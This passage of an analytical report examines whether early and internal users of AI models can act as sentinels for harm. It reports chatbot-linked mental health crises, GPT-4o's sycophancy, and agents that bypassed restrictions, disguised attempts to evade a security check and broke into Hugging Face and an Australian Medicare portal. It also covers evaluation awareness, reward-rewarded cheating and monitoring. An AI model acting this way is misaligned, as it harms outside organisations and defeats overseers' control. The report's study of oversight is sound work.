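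Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013% agrees well with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages from all kinds of people. The hospital count is also likely to be too low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. PsyPost reported that a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. That search would also have missed any chatbot use that nobody had recorded.

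### Whether chatbots cause the harm

None of these figures shows that a chatbot made anyone ill, since some users would have had a crisis anyway. The illness can also cause the heavy use, because someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot when they can't sleep or have quarrelled with their family. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the published cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

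The Vanderbilt study leaves the same doubt. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Of the 28 interactions, 24 were recorded after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing fits the suspicion that sycophantic replies are to blame, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had probably become more likely to ask about them.

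Better evidence would come from giving similar users different versions of a model and tracking their health. Without such a comparison, it would be a mistake to assume that ChatGPT harmed the 700,000 people in the table, but the quality of its replies matters unusually much for them. If a suicidal person asks a chatbot for help, a reply that encourages suicide is dangerous even if the chatbot played no part in making them suicidal.

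Some harms also develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Each reply may look safe on its own. A tester who starts a new conversation for every attack would miss this drift, and even a tester as vulnerable as these users might not use the model for long enough before release to experience it.

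### Children and speakers of other languages

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a national survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which a quarter said they had used chatbots for mental health support.

Aquilina also describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations after a week without sleep. They confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and cold symptoms, and the doctors investigated physical causes, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. But the exchange shows that a child may use a model very differently from an expert. An engineer who asked about past lives would probably do so out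 of curiosity and not believe that the answers were true of them.

Adults still have to judge whether a version built for younger users works. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product in October 2026 and found that it failed in five key areas. The verdict depends on the group's own standards and doesn't measure how often teenagers are harmed. But it shows that outsiders who concentrate on one kind of user can find faults in a product made for that user, even after the developer has judged it ready for release.

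Children are hard to include among the first testers because a developer can't hire them as red teamers the way it hires adults, and exposing them to an untested model is harder to justify. Adult testers can pretend to be 14, but they have to guess what 14-year-olds would ask and which answers would harm them. Ratings by teenagers, or records of problems with earlier models, could correct some of those guesses.

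A safeguard may also be less reliable in languages in which the developer has done less training and testing. Angell and colleagues found that even within English, rewording a harmful question can make a harmful answer far more likely. Translation changes the words much more than rewording does, so good results in English are limited evidence about other languages.

An average over all users can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose a model mishandles 1% of crisis conversations in most languages, but 10% in a language that accounts for 2% of all crisis conversations. The overall rate would be 1.18%, which is barely distinguishable from 1%, while speakers of that language would face ten times the risk. A developer would notice this only by reporting results separately for each language.

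Translating English test questions would help, but the translations would keep English speakers' ways of describing trouble. People may express despair through local idioms, religious ideas or bodily complaints. OpenAI draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries and may recognise some of these expressions. However, the company's published rates of distress are worldwide figures that are not broken down by language or age.

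### Distress and misplaced trust among insiders

Familiarity with AI does not protect everyone from these harms. In July 2025, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have had a mental health crisis linked to ChatGPT. One case can't show how common such crises are among insiders.

In some respects, early users may resemble the patients at risk more closely than the public does. The 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study had a median age of 27.5, and 68% were male. The red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China were also mostly young men. But people who hold demanding jobs tend to be reasonably well, and someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to be at work testing a model. Employees may also avoid confiding in a system that their employer monitors. Staff are therefore probably less likely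 than the public to show signs of a crisis in their conversations with the model, but nobody has published the rate, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Experts may also trust a model too readily in their own field, because they have seen it succeed many times and checking a long piece of work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. The low rate of disempowerment in software conversations is not evidence against this, because Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs and personal decisions, and filtered out purely technical work. Their figures would not include a programmer who accepts faulty code without reading it.

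Experts' experience is more useful as a warning when they are as easily fooled as everyone else. In the booking task that Williams and colleagues devised, the user could not see whether the model's attempt to book had failed, so the model could falsely report success even to someone who knew how language models work. Staff who used a new agent to book their own travel would get the same false report as the public, and would find out at the airport that they had no ticket.

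## Why internal deployment is an exposure of its own

Employees who let an AI agent work on company systems often take more risk than customers will, because the model may be unfinished and have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. These conditions help satisfy the second premise of the sentinel argument, that early users are at least as exposed as later users will be. They also cast doubt on the fourth premise, that harm stays within the first group, because an agent with broad access can hurt people who have never used it.

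### What is different inside the company

According to Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones, more access to the company's systems, and more sensitive work to do.

Staff also use unfinished versions of a model. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the company adjusted the model's training more than once in response to its behavior. Anthropic reports that all of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions.

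Some internal models are stronger than anything the public can use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. The gap may widen, because a company with a model that is good at AI research may prefer to withhold it so as not to help its competitors.

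Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. They need these versions to measure what a model can do, but an employee could misuse one. In a 2025 survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, one company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for outside release. At least one company had opened a model to staff at large before outsiders finished testing it.

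Staff tend to give a model wider permissions as they come to trust it. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they gave it wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often. Anthropic considered it the best-behaved model it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk of harm from its own misbehaviour. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

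Long runs increase the exposure because small risks accumulate over an agent's actions, as they do over many queries. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing damage, about one in ten tasks of 10,000 actions will do damage. A company can also run many agents at once, and if they communicate, one agent's bad idea can spread to the others. Their failures are then no longer independent, although the rule of three assumes they are.

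Developers also use their models to build the next ones. OpenAI's researchers, for example, have used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a faulty or compromised model could plant weaknesses in a later model's code or training data. The harm might then reach the public months later through the newer model. Charnock and colleagues count this kind of work as internal deployment even if the public can use the same model, because the danger comes from what the model does inside the company.

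Outsiders have examined these conditions fairly closely once, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, tested the companies' most capable internal models and received private information about how staff used and monitored them. It assessed whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier for agents within months.

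The companies had some control over what METR could publish. They could redact private information or leave the project without anyone being told. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support or that mattered little to its assessment. The report is still better evidence than a company's own account, because the companies had no right to approve its conclusions.

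### Staff as sentinels for agents

Staff can be better sentinels than the public for one kind of harm, which is an agent overstepping its instructions. Staff give the agent more freedom and harder work, and their employer can inspect what it did.

Anthropic found a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material that an employee had not wanted to make public. Anthropic's automated tests had given little idea of how serious such incidents could be, because they do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

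Small pilots with outside partners revealed no serious incidents of this kind. Their smaller scale may be enough to explain this. Anthropic's monitors flagged attempts by the model to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, and many of these attempts failed. If a serious incident occurred in one task in 100,000, staff who gave the model five million tasks would see about 50, while partners who gave it 5,000 would have a 95% chance of seeing none.

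What staff learn about an early version applies only partly to the released one. Anthropic's monitoring found that early versions covered up a violation in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and found no clear case in the final version. But if the final version covered up an average of one violation per million sessions, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no case in a million sessions. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million clean sessions with the final version, and sessions with earlier versions can't be added to the total. Similarly, in the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, results from volunteers who took lower doses revealed little about the dose that proved dangerous.

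### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found a problem with a model through internal use and tried to fix it. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When it met a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

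In one internal evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI told it to report its results only on an internal chat channel. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post results publicly, after spending an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival model, Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure seems to have harmed no one, but OpenAI could not undo it.

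In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It told the user that it was avoiding the check.

OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
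- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

The monitor has to follow the whole sequence because each step may look acceptable on its own even when the result is not.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model had tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported that it had seen no further serious circumvention of the safeguards.

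This is good evidence that closely watched staff can find faults that fixed tests miss, and that a company can act on them before a wider release. The evidence that the changes worked is weaker, because the replay was small, the model might not behave the same way twice, and OpenAI judged the results itself. The clean record since then applies only to staff use with the new safeguards. During some of those weeks, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's systems in a test that ran without those safeguards.

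### Harm to people outside the company

An internal model can harm people who haven't agreed to take part and don't know that it exists, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial has agreed to take part and bears most of the harm if the drug is dangerous. Stopping the model may not undo what it has already done, just as a drug's effects may continue after the investigators stop giving it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) uses this to argue against relying on pre-release tests. Such tests make sense for cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users. But METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before release, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it. A test after months of internal use comes too late to prevent any of these.

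Theft is especially hard to fit into the sentinel argument. Staff could use a model for a year without harm, and a thief could still copy it and remove the safeguards. Stopping internal use would not remove the risk of theft, because the trained model would still be on the company's computers.

METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before they are used. Apollo Research found that the chemical, biological, nuclear and aviation industries all have strict rules for handling dangerous products, even if those products never reach the market. For harm to outsiders, a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses may be a better precedent than a phase I clinic. A virus could escape from such a laboratory without making any of the scientists ill, so their good health is not enough to show that the laboratory is safe.

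METR still considers testing before release necessary, since it can prevent many harms caused by outside users, but it objects to treating an unreleased model as completely safe. In January 2025 this argument rested largely on hypothetical cases, but real ones had occurred by the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that hundreds of agents took part.

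The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal data and to credentials used by its services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered the public models or datasets on its platform. The company had to rebuild some of its systems, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

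OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services as part of the incident. They had taken control of part of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, too. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. A security alert at OpenAI led investigators to the agents on 19 July, and they linked them to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Axios noted in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that this was one day after the company published its account of the paused model.

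OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alert. One team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The staff in Rennes made a similar mistake when they gave five volunteers another dose after the first volunteer fell ill, but there the danger was to people already in the trial.

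A research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and has since deactivated, was mainly responsible, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often released models will harm the public, especially when their normal safeguards are on. But it is strong evidence against the fourth premise, because a model that the public never used harmed people outside the company.

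### The Medicare portal breach

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The breach happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, while the agent was working on a task about medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the safeguards that public models usually have.

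OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, that the agent had read parts of the system's internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

The direct harm was small, but it took a long time to come to light:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
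|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the system |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff found the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister disclosed the breach |

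The agency therefore had no warning from OpenAI for 83 days, and the public learned of the breach after 97. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information.

The agency caused part of the delay, because nobody there noticed the email for a day and a half, but most of it came before OpenAI sent anything. A volunteer who feels ill can tell a doctor at once, whereas an outside organisation that doesn't know about a test can't report its side effects and depends on the developer to find them. If OpenAI had counted its incidents at the end of July, it would apparently have missed this one.

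### Staff use, testing and training

Developers run models in three settings: staff use, testing and training. The term "internal deployment" can hide this distinction. Each setting exposes different people to different risks.

Staff usually use a model to get a task done, and they may notice if it goes wrong. The harm often falls on the company, as when Mythos Preview stopped other researchers' evaluations. Customers will use the model in much the same way, so these incidents are the most useful for predicting what will happen after release.

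Developers often run models under harsher conditions than customers do. To learn the most a model can do, they may remove safeguards and set problems that have no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. The agents most responsible had also used an enormous amount of computation. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to create such conditions, although one who leaves an agent working on an impossible task for days might come closer.

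Tests of Anthropic's models, like tests of OpenAI's, have harmed outsiders. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put it online. Anthropic searched for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and found no others as severe. OpenAI reported that two of its outside testing partners had found cases of its models exceeding the limits of a test. Trusted testers can therefore harm others even when they follow the developer's usual practice of testing without safeguards.

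Models can take actions with real effects during training, before they have even early users. At OpenAI, the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access began in training runs in May, weeks before the Hugging Face test. The company later found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during one of these runs and that the training had rewarded them. Delaying staff access to a model therefore does not prevent harm from its training, whereas a drug company can prevent harm to volunteers by delaying the first dose.

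The Medicare breach is harder to classify. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, so it probably happened during one of them rather than during an employee's work. The task was ordinary research on medical spending, so a developer can't assume that only cybersecurity tests need strict isolation.

Counts that mix these settings are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some came from deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, many attempts to get around safeguards had failed, and most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is a poor estimate of the danger to customers, but it does show that a developer may run so many tests that even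 rare misbehaviour occurs regularly.

### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same wording, require developers of frontier models to publish a plan explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Before using a model extensively inside the company, developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

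Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also protect against insider threats and against models that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The Code gives companies clearer guidance on internal use than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't specify whether it covers such use.

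These rules leave developers a good deal of freedom. Delaney and colleagues note that the American laws require companies to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for them. Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployment. They suggest reporting how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Companies would give the public a summary and share the sensitive details with regulators or auditors.

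The American duties on internal use are also about catastrophes. Anthropic's framework for complying with such rules gives more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or a billion dollars in damage, as examples of the scale of harm it covers. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the Medicare breach came close to that. A company could therefore have a good plan for preventing a catastrophe and still be slow to tell a small organisation that an agent had entered its systems.

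As Delaney and colleagues explain, SB 53 separately gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. The EU Code gives companies two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. Whether a smaller break-in counts depends on how the rules define "critical safety incident" and "serious incident". Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was preparing its own framework for reporting misbehaviour found in training, testing and deployment. Australia, which learned of its breach only through OpenAI's email, plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

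### The case for a closed setting

Most internal use is uneventful. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. None had triggered the highest level of alert, meant for serious misbehaviour such as sustained scheming. About 1,000 had triggered a moderate alert, or one in 20,000 even if there were only 20 million sessions, and many of those came from red-teaming. The monitor had also caught every case that employees reported separately.

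A company can monitor how its own staff use a model more closely than it can monitor the public, and it can withdraw a model quickly when few people depend on it. OpenAI's pause is an example. Without internal deployment, customers would be the first to use a new agent for real work. Many would have no monitor or security team, and some would be slower to notice when the agent did something wrong. If a model is going to delete the wrong files, it is better for that to happen at the company that built it, where engineers can find out why.

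These arguments strongly support letting staff use a model before the public does, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders are safe in the meantime. OpenAI's reassuring figures date from before the summer incidents and cover employees' coding sessions. The Hugging Face incident began in training and testing, where OpenAI did not have the same safeguards. A monitor can find no serious problems in employees' coding sessions while agents elsewhere in the company are attacking outsiders.

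According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. Security researchers agree that simple fixes could have prevented parts of it. Other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can foresee every way a persistent agent might escape its limits. The Medicare breach somewhat supports these doubts, because it happened three weeks earlier, during a much more ordinary task.

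The closed setting is an advantage only if it is in fact closed. OpenAI has responded by isolating its test environments more strictly, limiting their internet access and using more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. In September it also paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These measures protect outsiders before any employee uses a new model.

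## Whether problems are shown, noticed and reported

OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare breach is a reason to doubt the third premise of the sentinel argument, that early users' problems come to light before the wider release. For this to happen, the fault has to appear during early use, someone has to recognise it as a fault, and a report of it has to reach the people who decide on the release.

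Missed cases weaken the rule of three. If only a fraction *q* of cases reach the decision-makers, the upper limit on the harm rate after a clean record among *n* people is about 3/(*nq*) instead of 3/*n*, and adding testers doesn't help if *q* is zero. Suppose a fault appears half as often for testers as it would for the public, testers notice it 40% of the time, and they report half of what they notice. Then *q* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, and a clean record among 3,000 testers gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same as a perfectly reported clean record among 300.

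### Models that can recognise a test

A language model responds to whatever is in its input, which may include signs that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise such signs. A drug, by contrast, acts the same way in a trial as in a patient's home, although volunteers who expect a headache may be more likely to report one.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study on forecasting how models will behave after release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use. They took transcripts of the model's real conversations with ChatGPT users and of conventional tests, gave each one to a separate run of GPT-5.2, and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test as evaluations,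 compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

The researchers also ran automated monitors on the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. One monitor checked for explicit statements that the model's alignment was being tested. Another checked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's work will be overseen or scored.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
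|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed with a new answer | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Coding problems (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column measures what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considers while answering. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but it rarely reasoned about oversight while solving one. It reasoned about oversight much more often in the tests for scheming and cheating, where a change in behaviour would matter most. The monitors also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

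Most of the tests had obvious giveaways in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests had similar features. Williams and colleagues report that many came from people informally testing what the model could do or wanting help with school assignments, but this is an impression from reading examples, and they give no count.

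If the impression is right, it is a problem for the sentinel argument, because early users test models informally. An employee who has just received a new model may well try it on a favourite puzzle or ask it for something it should refuse. The model could take such a conversation for a test even though nobody planned it as one. The 5.4% figure excludes employees' use of ChatGPT, so the rate among early users could be much higher.

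As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the conversations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 5% of the public's conversations as tests, the public will see misbehaviour in 0.95 per 1,000 conversations. If it classifies half of early users' conversations as tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5 per 1,000. A conventional test that the model classifies correctly 99% of the time would find misbehaviour in only 0.01 per 1,000, which is 1/95 of the public rate.

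The study does not show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. A developer that knows a model can recognise tests still has to find out whether the results overstate or understate how well the model behaves.

Staff who use a model for their own work avoid much of this difficulty, because a request to fix a fault in the company's code is a real task and looks like one. This is another reason to trust what staff find on the job more than what they find while trying a model out.

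### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can show a fault openly to thousands of people and still pass its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. In one stage of training for such updates, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It was also meant to make better use of memory of past conversations and of more recent data.

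Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the new model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

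The company then ran a live test with a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like the update.

Only the hands-on testers had reservations. These experienced staff talked to each new model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

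OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the users who had tried it had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
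| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The experts sensed something that did not show up in the users' ratings. The users in the live test were surely closer to the public than OpenAI's model designers were in the traits discussed earlier, such as occupation and familiarity with AI. But OpenAI had, in effect, asked them whether they liked the answers, and people tend to like agreement. Even a group that matches the public perfectly can give a misleading result if the developer measures approval instead of harm.

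The live test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. Any fault that earned the model more approval would have looked like an improvement in both training and the live test, and a larger live test would only have measured that approval more precisely.

It also mattered that the experts did not name the fault. If someone had said "sycophancy", the company could have written test questions within days and compared the new version with the old one. The company could not measure "slightly off", and could easily read it as a matter of taste. The experts may have missed the problem because they were checking the model's manner, while the danger was in how its agreement might affect a person who relied on it. OpenAI wrote that it had not focused on people's use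 of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

The testers' unease may have been less reliable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt that way about most updates, their comments carried little information. The company still promised to take such impressions more seriously and to block a launch over them even when the ratings were good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

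OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was obviously too agreeable and many people were using it. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months, since its users would have had even less reason to complain. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### Paid volunteers who hide symptoms

Investigators in drug trials often depend on volunteers to report symptoms such as headaches or nausea. Volunteers have a reason not to report them, because a reaction to the drug can end their part in the trial. McManus and Fisher (2018), in *To Report or Not to Report*, interviewed 131 healthy American volunteers about this choice because of a concern that people who join trials for money routinely fail to report symptoms. Volunteers also tend to play down their symptoms or blame them on something else.

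Some trial participants deceive investigators before the trial starts. According to Stanford's Scope blog, a review of 90 papers found that between 3% and 25% of healthy participants used some form of deceit. In one study of experienced participants, who averaged 12 trials a year, 75% had withheld information to avoid exclusion. Live Science's *Medical Research Subjects Who Lie Can Mess Up Study Results* reports that more than 40% of this group of 100 had taken part in two studies at once without telling the researchers. A quarter had exaggerated symptoms to get into a study.

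*Stories like ours continue*, a study of former serial volunteers in South India, describes how far some went to hide their age or health problems. One man was over 50 when he joined a trial open only to people under 45. His documents gave his age as 39, and the deception was discovered only after his death. Another volunteer had recurring headaches and mildly raised blood pressure from earlier trials, and hid both at screening.

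These lies distort the results in different ways. A volunteer who hides a headache makes the drug look safer than it is. One who hides an existing illness may make it look more dangerous, and one who is secretly taking a second experimental drug makes it hard to tell which drug caused a reaction. Even honest volunteers may differ in what they think is worth mentioning. Skommer, Gunesh and Polasek (2024), in *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies*, argue from their own experience as investigators that volunteers' personalities can affect what they report, especially in trials of drugs that act on the mind.

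Clinics have ways to rely less on volunteers' honesty. Fisher and Walker explain that confining volunteers to the clinic allows staff to carry out frequent procedures. A kidney test can show a problem that a volunteer hasn't reported, though staff still depend on the volunteer to mention a headache.

Like a blood test, developers' automated monitors can detect problems with agents without relying on an employee to complain. But developers have no comparable test for subtler harms. A transcript can show that a model agreed with someone, but not what the person did afterwards.

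### Warnings from employees

An employee who reports a fault in a model usually loses much less than a volunteer who reports a symptom. Finding faults may be part of the job, and the fault is in a product rather than the employee's body. The employer also wants to know about faults that would embarrass it after release.

The incentives change when a report would delay the release or has to go outside the company. Many employees of AI companies hold shares in their employer, so they can gain financially from a successful launch. They also owe the company confidentiality, which limits what they may tell regulators, researchers or the press. Owning shares can also give them a reason to report a problem, because a disastrous release could lower the shares' value. But a delay is certain and immediate, while the disaster may never happen. Trusted testers may feel a milder pressure to stay silent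 if they hope for access to the next model.

A warning may have no effect even when it reaches a company's executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report about two OpenAI employees who emailed executives months before agents attacked Hugging Face. They warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the *Times*, which saw the messages, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

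These employees did what the third premise requires of early users, and early enough. The failure came after their report. OpenAI has since added better monitors, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, the monitors raised a flag more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI already knew about the breach when it ran the replay, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident. A flag is also useful only if someone is willing to stop a test because of it.

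### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, and had co-written the study of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2.

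OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied dismissing the three researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not disclose the specific reasons.

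The researchers gave their own account in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

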